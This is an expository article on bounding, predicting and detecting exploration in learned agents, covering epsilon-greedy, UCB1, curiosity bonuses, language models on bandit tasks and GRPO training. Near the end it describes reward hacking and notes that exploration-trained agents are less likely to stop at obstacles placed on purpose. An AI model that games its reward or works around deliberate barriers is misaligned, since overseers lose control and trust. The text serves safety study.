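# Bounding, predicting and detecting exploratory behaviour in learned AI agents

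## Exploration and how far a simple rule makes it predictable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting on an environment and receiving a score for the results. At each step the agent picks an action, observes what follows, and receives a number, the reward, from a scoring rule the developer chose. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task, together with any reasoning the agent writes out.

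Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes the probability of a trajectory as the product of the policy's probability of choosing each action and the environment's probability of returning each observation. A developer can often get the action probabilities from the agent, but the environment's probabilities are usually unknown. This is why the agent has to learn, and it limits nearly every calculation below.

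An agent that doesn't know its environment has to try things. An action is exploratory if the agent takes it by chance or for what it may reveal, rather than because it already rates that action best. Exploitation is taking the action with the best current estimate. A step used for one can't be used for the other. In an example from the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), someone who always drives the known road to the supermarket never finds out whether another road is shorter.

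Developers and safety researchers want to bound, predict and detect exploratory actions. Bounding means limiting which of them can occur, or how often. Predicting means estimating beforehand which will occur and at what rate. Detecting means recognising them while they happen or afterwards. Being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. A locked door limits what a robot can do even if nobody can predict what it will try, and an accurate forecast of one accident per thousand hours doesn't help anyone recognise the accident.

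When the agent explores also matters. During training, exploration supplies the experience from which the agent learns, and a developer who controls it by a formula can switch it off before release. The agent then always takes its top-rated action, which may still be a bad one. Agents that keep learning after release also keep exploring. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, calls for agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Training in simulation avoids the expense of real accidents, such as helicopter crashes, during the learning period.

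This section covers rule-based exploration, where a formula written by the developer determines when the agent explores, independently of what the agent has learned. Trained networks can also explore without such a formula while their weights are fixed. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) turned off the randomness in a language model's output to see how much deliberate exploration remained.

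### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

The best-known rule has one setting, a number ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it rates best, the "greedy" one, and with probability ε it draws an action at random. If there are k actions and the draw is uniform over all of them, then

P(greedy action) = 1 − ε + ε/k

P(any other given action) = ε/k

Suppose an agent has four actions and ε is 0.1. One action is harmful in a single state, where the agent spends 1 step in 20. The agent never rates the harmful action best, so it takes that action only when a random draw selects it. The chance of this is 0.1/4, or 0.025, on each step in the dangerous state, and 0.025/20, or 0.00125, per step overall. In 10,000 steps the agent will take the harmful action 12.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The chance that it never does so is 0.99875 to the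 power 10,000, or roughly 4 in a million.

The average depends on how the random draw is coded. In *Learning to Play*, the draw excludes the greedy action, which raises the average to 16.7. Both versions produce what the textbook calls a soft policy, which gives every possible action a probability above zero. An agent following such a policy can avoid harmful actions over a long run only by luck.

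The natural remedy is to reduce ε as the agent learns. If ε is 1/t at step t, the expected number of random draws in 10,000 steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8. One draw in 80 results in the harmful action in the dangerous state, so the average number of harmful actions drops to about 0.12, and the agent has roughly an 88% chance of taking none.

The agent makes this hundredfold gain by learning less about its actions. The example has 20 states with 4 actions each, and fewer than ten random draws are too few to try all 80 combinations. With so little evidence, the premise that the agent never rates the harmful action best is hard to believe. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a rate proportional to 1/t suffices for learning in problems with a single state, but the constant in front is large. Their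 schedule sets ε to cK/(d²t), capped at 1, where K is the number of actions, d is a lower limit on how much worse the second-best action is than the best, and c should exceed about 5.

With c = 5, four actions and d = 0.2, that comes to 500/t. The agent would act entirely at random for its first 500 steps and make about 2,000 random draws in 10,000 steps. Applied to the example, the schedule would produce about 25 harmful actions, twice as many as the constant ε of 0.1. This comparison is loose, because the theorem covers one state and the example has twenty. The schedule does better than the constant ε only in longer runs. In their experiments, Auer and colleagues found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all the reward distributions they tried.

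Epsilon-greedy treats a slightly inferior action and a terrible one alike. Softmax, also known as Boltzmann exploration, ties the probability of each action to its estimated value. Write Q(s, a) for the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Then

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) ÷ [sum of exp(Q(s, b)/τ) over all actions b]

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature the agent picks all actions about equally often, and as τ approaches zero it always takes the top-rated one. According to *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, an agent at a temperature of 1 takes an action valued two points below another about 14% as often.

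In the four-action example, suppose a softmax agent rates the harmful action two points below three equally good ones. At temperature 1, it takes the harmful action in 4.3% of its visits to the dangerous state, or about 22 times in 10,000 steps. At temperature 0.5, it does so about 3 times. But before the agent has learned anything, all four estimates are equal, and the harmful action has a 25% chance at each visit, whatever the temperature. If the estimates stayed equal for 1,000 steps, the agent would take the harmful action about as often in those steps as the epsilon-greedy agent does in 10,000. A developer using softmax can therefore calculate the probability of any action at any moment from the current estimates, but can't calculate later probabilities before training, because they depend on estimates the agent hasn't yet learned. With epsilon-greedy, the developer can do this before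 training by assuming only that the harmful action never has the highest estimate.

### UCB1 and the cost of finding out

A rule can also aim its exploration at what the agent knows least about. The standard setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine: there is a single state, and the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each of which pays a random reward around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. UCB1, the algorithm that Auer and colleagues analysed, first pulls every arm once. After that it gives each arm a score in every round and pulls the one with the highest score:

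score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

Here t counts the rounds so far and N counts how often the agent has pulled that arm. The second term is large for arms with few pulls and shrinks as pulls accumulate. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", because the arm's true average is very unlikely to lie above the score. The rule has no randomness, so the same rewards always lead to the same pulls.

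For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm in n rounds is at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

where Δ, the gap, is the difference between the best arm's true average and this one's. The proof is short enough to follow. For UCB1 to prefer the inferior arm, at least one of three things must hold: the best arm's observed average is unluckily low, the inferior arm's is unluckily high, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half the gap. After 8 ln n / Δ² pulls the bonus has become too small for that last possibility, which gives the first term of the bound (rounding up to a whole number adds the 1). A standard inequality then limits the chance of either kind of bad luck at round t to 1/t⁴. Summing those chances over all rounds and all possible pull counts gives at most π²/3, about 3.3.

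With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 8 × 9.21 / 0.04, or about 1,842, and the whole bound is about 1,846. On average, the agent wastes at most about 18% of its rounds on that arm. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds add only about 460 pulls. The gap has a much larger effect. At a gap of 0.05, the bound is about 29,000 pulls, which is uninformative because the agent has only 10,000 rounds.

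An upper bound is also a poor forecast of how often the algorithm will pull the worse arm. In *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) derived the actual pull counts for rewards with Gaussian noise by comparing the algorithm with an idealised, noise-free version in which all arms' scores stay equal. For two arms with a gap of 0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 rounds, their equation gives about 310 pulls of the worse arm. At that point the worse arm has a bonus of about 0.244 and the better arm, after 9,690 pulls, has one of about 0.044, so the difference in bonuses equals the gap. The prediction is about a sixth of the bound, though the comparison is rough because the two results assume different kinds of reward. Han and colleagues also caution about relying on averages, because the pull counts are heavy-tailed even though the noise is not,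 and a few runs can have far more pulls of the worse arm than the typical run.

No strategy that learns well can stop trying inferior arms altogether. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins that the number of pulls of each inferior arm must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. For two arms that pay out 60% and 40% of the time, the formula gives about 114 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds, though it strictly holds only in the limit of very long runs.

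These guarantees weaken outside the bandit setting. In full reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and its reward may arrive much later, so the agent's early estimates are neither random samples nor independent. According to *Exploration and Exploitation*, developers in this setting typically have to test what works in practice.

### Counting exploration is not counting harm

All of the results so far concern frequency. In the epsilon-greedy example, the developer can predict from the rule alone that 10,000 steps will contain about 1,000 random draws, 750 of which select a non-greedy action. To get from 750 to 12.5 harmful actions, the developer also needed to know which action was harmful, in which state, and how often the agent would be in that state. That last quantity changes as the agent learns, because the share of time it spends in a state depends on its policy.

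The UCB1 bound has the same limitation. If the worse arm only gives less reward, pulling it 310 times loses 62 units of reward, which is tolerable. The theorem would still hold if pulling that arm burned out a motor, but then even one pull is too many, and UCB1 always makes that pull in its opening round.

The classic statement of this problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where Amodei and colleagues call it safe exploration. They write that every autonomous learning agent must sometimes take "actions that don't seem ideal given current information" to learn, and that such actions are dangerous because the agent doesn't understand their consequences well. The worst result in an Atari game is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground, and other agents can get into states they can't leave. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. As *The Ethics of Advanced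 AI Assistants* (2024) retells it, the robot should be able to experiment with faster ways of mopping without ever putting the mop into an electrical outlet.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues noted that epsilon-greedy makes no attempt to avoid danger. They thought a little prior knowledge would often be enough to explore more safely. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. In 2016, developers mostly hard-coded the avoidance of known disasters, for instance with a routine that overrides the policy when a helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could write down every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

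*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019), a doctoral thesis on robotics, distinguishes two situations. In the first, people can state what safety means but don't know the environment. For example, "Do not crash into obstacles" is a clear requirement for a flying robot, but nobody yet knows which control commands lead to a crash. In the second, people haven't managed to state what they want, so the agent would behave badly even with perfect knowledge of the environment. The thesis addresses the first because it is more tractable. Most mathematical work on constraints and on shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions, also needs a stated definition of safety. Berkenkamp agrees with the arithmetic above that ordinary random exploration is likely to break a safety requirement at some point, because it eventually tries every action.

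The 2016 paper also warns that more sophisticated exploration may do more harm than random exploration. A coherent plan carried out over many steps can go wrong in ways that scattered random actions can't. Suppose that in the four-action example, harm requires three particular non-greedy actions in a row. The epsilon-greedy agent produces that sequence with probability 0.025³, or about 1 in 64,000, at each opportunity, because it returns to its preferred course after nearly every random draw. An agent that decides to explore what lies three steps off its usual path will take all three steps in a row.

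### Curiosity bonuses

The same arithmetic makes epsilon-greedy useless when the reward lies many steps away. The standard test became Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must collect keys and cross deadly obstacles before scoring much. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared exploration methods on the game and found that epsilon-greedy did badly, while methods that rewarded the agent for novelty consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored more.

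With those methods, the agent receives e + i at each step, where e is the reward from the game and i is a bonus for reaching something new. In a small environment, the bonus can be a simple function of a count, such as 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times, and the developer can work out by hand how fast it fades. When the states are screens of pixels, almost none repeats exactly, so counting fails. The method must instead judge how similar a new screen is to old ones, and random network distillation uses a neural network to do this.

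The method uses two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). These numbers mean nothing. The second network, the predictor, trains on the screens that the agent has seen to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

i(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

where g(x) is the predictor's guess. On familiar kinds of screen the predictor has had practice and the error is small. On unfamiliar ones it is large, and the agent's policy learns to go where the error is large.

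The bonus helped agents explore. Burda and colleagues reported a mean score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same training algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, still found more than half of the rooms.

The consequences of random network distillation are clearly harder for a developer to calculate than those of UCB1. The formula for the distillation bonus fits on one line, but its value depends on the predictor's weights, which depend on every screen the agent has seen. Prediction error also comes from sources other than novelty. Researchers knew one of them as the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what happens next can keep earning the bonus by watching television static, which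 nobody can predict. Random network distillation avoids this problem by design because the target's output for a given screen never varies and so is learnable in principle.

For comparison, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent with the older kind of bonus, the error in predicting the next observation, and it scored 400. By the end of training the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't tell which room it will be in after the next step, and its prediction error never falls. This randomness had the same effect as putting a television in the game, and the researchers learned of it by watching the agent.

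Once the agent with the improved bonus had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects: jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, and getting on and off vanishing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into and stay in, and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If so, the bonus systematically encourages danger, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration took no account of it. The researchers also let the curiosity reward continue past "game over", which probably adds to the effect. They reasoned that an agent that loses all future reward by dying becomes too cautious to explore.

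Even the broad course of a run is hard to predict. Burda and colleagues ran one of their settings with five random starting points and later with ten, and found a large discrepancy in the scores. They thought this was probably because results on this game depend on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right out of the first room.

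## Exploration learned by a neural network

Exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy and UCB1 are separate from what the agent learns. In meta-reinforcement learning, the network itself learns how to explore. It trains on many different tasks and learns how to handle new ones, including how to find out what it needs to know.

Duan and colleagues, in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, described the method in 2016. Both used a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers as a memory and updates it at every step. In *RL²*, the training program draws a task at random, such as a maze with a hidden goal, and the network plays several episodes in it. At each step the network receives its current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. Its memory carries over between episodes of the same task,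 and the program clears it when it draws a new task. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward across all the episodes in a task.

Training maximises the network's total score across all episodes. A network that wanders through the maze in the first episode scores poorly in that episode, but it can go straight to the goal in every later one if its memory holds the location. Weights that produce this pattern have a higher total score than weights that repeat the same guess, so training favours them. After the developer freezes the weights, the network still searches each new maze and stops searching once it has found the goal. Researchers call this in-context exploration, which happens within one task and without any change to the weights.

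Wang and colleagues built a task that shows how far learned exploration can depart from a formula. The agent gets five pulls on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the rest pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identifies the arm that pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.2 means arm 2. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went to the arm that pays 5. This earns about 20.5 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary arms one at a time. UCB1 would run out of pulls before trying every arm once. The network's first pull is exploratory in the strict sense, since it goes to the arm with the lowest average payout. No setting in the network fixes how often it makes such pulls.

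### The Bayesian account

If training succeeds completely, so that no other policy would get more reward on average over the training tasks, the learned policy is Bayes-optimal for those tasks. It acts as if it started with the training distribution of tasks as its prior belief, updated that belief after every reward, and chose each action to maximize the expected total reward over the remaining steps. It needs no exploration bonus, because this expected total already includes the value of information that could change a later choice.

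A small example shows how exploration falls out of it. An agent faces two slot machines. One pays 1 unit 55% of the time, and the agent knows this. The other's payout rate varies from task to task, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the agent's first estimate is 50%. With one pull left, the known machine is the better choice. With two pulls left, the unknown machine is better, because a win raises its estimate to 2/3, a loss lowers it to 1/3, and the agent can stay or switch accordingly:

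unknown machine first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

known machine twice: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

With three pulls left, the advantage of trying the unknown machine grows from 0.008 to 0.075. A developer who knows the distribution of tasks can therefore calculate when a Bayes-optimal agent will explore.

Real training only approximates this optimum. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik and colleagues tested how closely, by training recurrent networks on prediction and bandit tasks small enough to have an exact Bayes-optimal solution. The networks behaved almost exactly like the exact solutions. The researchers then compared how the two kinds of agent worked internally, treating each as a state machine. They learned a translation from one agent's states to the other's and checked whether the translated states went on to produce the right outputs. The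 translation worked approximately, which suggests that the networks carried out something close to the Bayesian calculation rather than reaching similar outputs by a different method.

This makes learned exploration predictable when new tasks come from the distribution used in training. For small problems, the developer can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy. For larger ones, the developer can run the network on fresh tasks from the same distribution and count its actions.

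The argument gives no guarantee for tasks unlike those in training. Suppose that in every training task the unknown machine paid out less than half the time. The best policy for those tasks never tries it, because no result could make it look better than the known machine's 55%. If that agent later meets an unknown machine that pays out 90% of the time, it won't try that one either, so it will never discover the higher rate. Exploring too readily is the more worrying mistake for safety. If no training task contained an action that did lasting damage, the best policy for those tasks treats every untried action as a safe way to get information. Both examples assume that the network keeps reasoning like a Bayesian with an outdated belief. Training hasn't constrained its behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, so it could do something else.

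The account also covers the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers trained on records of other reinforcement-learning agents can carry out UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Commercial language models instead learn mostly by predicting text, followed by further training on tasks that outsiders rarely know. Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks that would serve as these models' starting belief, so researchers have had to measure how the models explore.

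### Language models on bandit problems

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem described in words. The model had five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time, but the model was not told which button was best. In every round, the prompt described the problem and listed the earlier choices and rewards, and the model chose a button. The main experiments lasted 100 rounds.

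Total reward is too noisy to separate good explorers from bad ones in such a short run, so the researchers looked for a sign of failure that would persist in longer runs. They counted a run as a "suffix failure" if the model never pressed the best button in the second half. An agent that has stopped pressing the best button gets no new evidence about it, so a longer run is unlikely to help. For comparison, they also ran UCB and a "greedy" algorithm that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far.

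| Agent | Runs | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% |
| Greedy algorithm | 1,000 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with a hint to explore | 10 | 70% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with averages for each button | 10 | 60% |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and a request to reason first | 10 | 30% |
| GPT-4, the same with a reminder to reason at the end | 10 | 0% |

With ten runs per prompt, a gap of ten points is a difference of one run, so most of the differences between the GPT-4 rows mean little. The overall pattern is better supported, with only the combination of model and prompt in the last row exploring well. The researchers repeated it with 40 runs of 200 rounds and found suffix failures in 3%. When they replaced the averages with the raw list of past rewards, the rate rose to 12%. Two other GPT-4 prompts, which asked for a probability for each button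 instead of a single choice, also avoided suffix failures, but the model kept pressing all five buttons about equally often and never settled on the best one.

One of the smaller experiments showed that isolated decisions can be a poor guide to exploration over a full run. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 the records of 30 rounds and asked only for the next choice. Two prompts that had failed over full runs produced choices in the range of the standard algorithms. Even UCB's behaviour depended heavily on the record. It picked the least-tried button 46% of the time after random play and 9% after its own play.

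In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 16 bandit tasks and four Google models. They scored each agent by how often it earned significantly more than its competitors. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 45.5% of its comparisons when given the raw history and 60.0% when given averages and counts, while UCB won 90.6%. Even with averages and counts, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly improved within a run. On tasks with payouts of 0 or 1, its share of best-arm pulls rose from 9.3% after 100 rounds to 10.7% after 1,000, while UCB's rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

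Further training helped much more. Nie and colleagues recorded UCB playing other bandit problems and trained Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history. Flash's win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, above the best result for the larger Pro. Some of the skill carried over to harder problems. After training on easy tasks with five arms, Flash won 48.4% of its comparisons on hard tasks with twenty, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model given averages and counts. But when the training histories included precomputed statistics, the trained model reached only 28.3%. The proven limit on UCB's pulls of bad arms also doesn't apply to a model that imitates UCB, because the model only approximates UCB's choices.

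A model can fail at bandit problems because it doesn't look for information or because it can't use what it has. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests these abilities separately. To test the use of information, the study gave models a record of rewards for five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, and worse as the record grew. This explains part of the 2024 failures, since an agent that misjudges its own record will settle on the wrong arm however it explores. GPT-5-mini, added in a later revision, was right every time. In harder puzzles, where the best arm also depended on numbers or objects in the situation, GPT-5.2 still did worse than a simple linear regression.

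The models did better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins asked them to pick 10 films for a given user out of 1,682, then had UCB1 find the best of the 10. The lists from Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B earned 672 and 735, compared with 570 for a random list. Language models can use prior knowledge of the options to start exploring from good candidates, whereas a rule such as epsilon-greedy ignores what the options are. This knowledge can also lead a model to favour some options before it has seen any evidence.

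### Newer models and the influence of names

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how much that preference matters by giving three models a three-armed bandit with rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and changing only the arms' names. They adapted the best prompt from Krishnamurthy and colleagues and let the models reason before choosing. They measured regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, on a scale from 0 (always the best arm) to 1 (always the worst).

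When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.15 to 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had 0.15, matching UCB1's 0.15. OLMo-3.1 32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. The payouts had no randomness, so one pull of each arm was enough to identify the best. The five buttons used in 2024 were much harder to tell apart, so the low regrets here may not show an advance on the 2024 results.

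The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on whether the prompt described slot machines, farming or clothing recommendations. In the clothing version, OLMo's regret was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option at every turn. These labels had little effect on Gemini, whose regret was 0.17 to 0.27, but its regret reached 0.56 when clothing names suggested the wrong choice. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but chance is unlikely to explain effects this large.

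They also found that negative rewards led to much more exploration. In the negative version, the rewards were −25, −50 and −75, the original rewards minus 100. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change UCB1's choices, because all its scores fall equally. A language model apparently treats a negative number as a sign that something is wrong and tries another arm. A developer could therefore unintentionally change how much an agent explores by rewording a menu or shifting the reward scale.

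In *Explore or Confirm?*, a preprint from the company Xstendyl, Karim and Keon (2026) tested more capable models on a problem closer to laboratory work. The agent searches 160,000 imaginary protein variants, of which only 7% work at all. It can make 60 measurements, each with random error, and then nominates one variant. Each measurement either tests a new variant or repeats a test of an earlier one. Neither choice is exploitation in the bandit sense, because only the final nomination counts towards the score.

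On a computer-generated problem, two simple scripts used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, Opus 4.7 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. All five models ended with a slightly worse nomination than the simpler script. The share of repeats also depended on the problem. On data from a real protein called GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol's share fell to 19%, and its average nomination was better than the best script's, though this lead is uncertain. On the same data, DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different variants in a run of 60 measurements.

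Karim and Keon investigated why three of the models repeated themselves so much. Giving the models a running summary of past readings, the kind of help GPT-4 had needed in 2024, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried variants reduced the share in all three. The models had apparently had trouble generating new variants to try, since most of those they proposed didn't work and the program rejected them. This differs from the failure in the bandit experiments, where the prompt always listed every option.

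The newer results change the 2024 finding, but less than the improvement in the models might suggest. GPT-5-mini does not make the errors in comparing averages that held GPT-4 back, and some models match UCB1 on an easy problem with neutral names. Exploration still varies widely with the model, the task and the wording. None of these experiments repeats the five-button test with a leading model reasoning at full length. Austin and colleagues turned reasoning on but used smaller models, while Karim and Keon used leading models with reasoning off or minimal.

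### Coverage, and training for it

A bandit has a short list of arms, but an agent in a house, a file system or a website has to discover what it can do there. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, introduced a measure for such places called Exploration Checkpoint Coverage. For each environment, the researchers draw up a list of facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as a reachable room, an important object or a condition for using a tool. The agent gets up to 100 steps and no task except to learn about its surroundings. Its score is

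coverage = checkpoints found ÷ checkpoints on the list

An agent that finds 7 of the 20 checkpoints in a simulated house has a coverage of 35%. Opening the same drawer ten times counts only once. A program can check the score against the record of the run, so no human or model has to judge it.

Ye and colleagues measured coverage in a household simulation, a set of science experiments and a crafting game. Qwen3-4B's average across the three fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 22.2% to 12.6%, and in the science environment the model stopped after about 7 steps, down from 63. An agent rewarded only for finishing known tasks has little incentive to explore, and these agents seem to have lost some of their tendency to do so.

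That result doesn't extend to every model trained on tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% in the same test and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%. Their developers haven't published enough about their training methods to explain the difference. Claude's result shows that not all language-model agents explore little, and a developer who tested only small open models would badly underestimate how much of an environment a stronger agent will examine.

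The researchers then rewarded exploration directly, using coverage as the reward. In their mixed schedule, the agent made five attempts at tasks for every attempt at free exploration. In the household simulation, the resulting agent had higher coverage than the agent trained only on tasks, whatever number of steps the researchers allowed. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks was also higher, at 77.2% compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Letting the agent explore and take notes before starting a task raised its success rate to 79.5%, but slightly lowered that of the agent trained only on tasks.

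When the agent trained only on tasks failed, 63.4% of its actions were repeats, often of a command that the environment had already rejected, and it never recovered from an error. With exploration training, repeats fell to 24.9% and the recovery rate rose to 20.1%. An agent that tries something else after a refusal is more useful, but it is also a safety concern because it is less likely to stop at an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

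Coverage measures how widely an agent explores the possibilities that researchers listed beforehand. It doesn't give the probability of any particular action, and actions missing from the list don't add to the score. Two agents with the same coverage could have tried very different numbers of risky actions.

Instructing an agent to explore takes fewer resources than retraining it, but the results are erratic. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) told agents operating a simulated Android phone to try alternatives when they met an unfamiliar screen. They tested four training methods with models of three sizes, and success fell in 8 of the 12 combinations. With one method, it fell by 3 to 5 points at every size. They argue that the agents couldn't tell when exploring was worthwhile, and propose rewarding agents during training for gathering information only where it makes later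 success more likely. If this works as intended, the agent itself judges when to explore, and the developer can't find out what it will judge by checking a setting.

### Random words and random actions

Language models have a setting that looks like the softmax temperature of simpler agents. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature sets how random each choice is. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) explain in *DORA Explorer* why temperature doesn't control exploration. The agent's action is a whole sequence of tokens, and randomness in the tokens doesn't necessarily produce a different action. The program that carries out the agent's commands may treat "Open the door" and "I'll try opening the door" as the same action. "Open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ in only one word but can lead to entirely different results.

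At a single token, the arithmetic is as simple as it was for softmax. Suppose a model has written "open the wooden" and, at temperature 1, gives "door" a probability of 95% and "box" 5%. At temperature 2 the probability of "box" becomes 19%, and at 0.5 it becomes 0.3%. But a language-model agent usually reasons before it acts, and the word it reaches depends on everything it has written before. The probability of an action is

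P(action) = sum of P(text) over every text that leads to the action

Each P(text) is the product of the probabilities of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the temperature changes all of them. There are far too many possible texts to add up their probabilities. If an agent phrased the same plan in a thousand ways, its output would look very random even though it did the same thing every time.

Experiments show only a loose connection between temperature and exploration. Gurjar and colleagues ran a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, on a bandit for 500 rounds, 20 times at each temperature. In 90% of runs at temperature 0, 90% at 0.7 and 85% at 1, the model never pulled the best arm in the second half of the run, which is called a suffix failure. No run failed this way at 1.5, although the model also produced more invalid commands. Temperature can therefore change what an agent tries, but in this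 case it had almost no effect between 0 and 1, and the behaviour changed abruptly between 1 and 1.5. For GPT-4 with the basic prompt, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found suffix failures in 50% of runs at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1, a difference of one run in ten. Harris and Slivkins found no significant effect of temperature in their puzzles on using past rewards.

Setting a language model's temperature to zero doesn't stop it from exploring. The one prompt that got GPT-4 to explore well in 2024 did so at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable token. GPT-4 explored by reasoning about which buttons it knew too little about. Unlike an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at zero, a language model at temperature zero can still decide to try something for what it may reveal, though it will make the same decision whenever it sees exactly the same text.

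Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the alternatives, has a similar weakness as a sign of exploration. Hua and colleagues point out that high entropy may only mean the model is unsure, and the action it takes may reveal nothing new.

Gurjar and colleagues try to restore a setting that adjusts the randomness of actions instead of words. Their method asks the model for a list of different candidate actions, removes those it has already tried in the same situation, and scores the rest by how probable and how consistent the model finds their wording. It then samples one from a softmax over the scores, with a parameter λ that controls how random the choice is. On the bandit, a schedule that raised λ over time lost 28.7 in reward, compared with 90.0 at temperature 0, 34.6 at temperature 1.5 and 17.6 for UCB. A developer can calculate the probability of each action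 on the list only after the model has written the list and supplied the scores. In text adventures, where no fixed schedule suited every game, the model chose λ at each step.

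## How reinforcement learning finds unintended actions in language-model agents

Adjusting the randomness in a model's choice of words is a poor way to control what a finished agent explores, but training depends on that randomness. It makes repeated attempts at the same task differ, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model has tried. Training then makes the behaviour that earns more reward more common. If the scoring program also rewards a method its designers didn't intend, that method becomes more common too, which researchers call reward hacking.

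### One training update

A common algorithm for training language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each update starts from a task, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests. The model makes a group of separate attempts, here eight, and the scorer gives each one a reward, here 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The algorithm then works out how well each attempt did relative to the group:

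advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of eight attempts passes. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, or −0.38. (Programs that use the slightly larger sample standard deviation get +2.47 and −0.35.) The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

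| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
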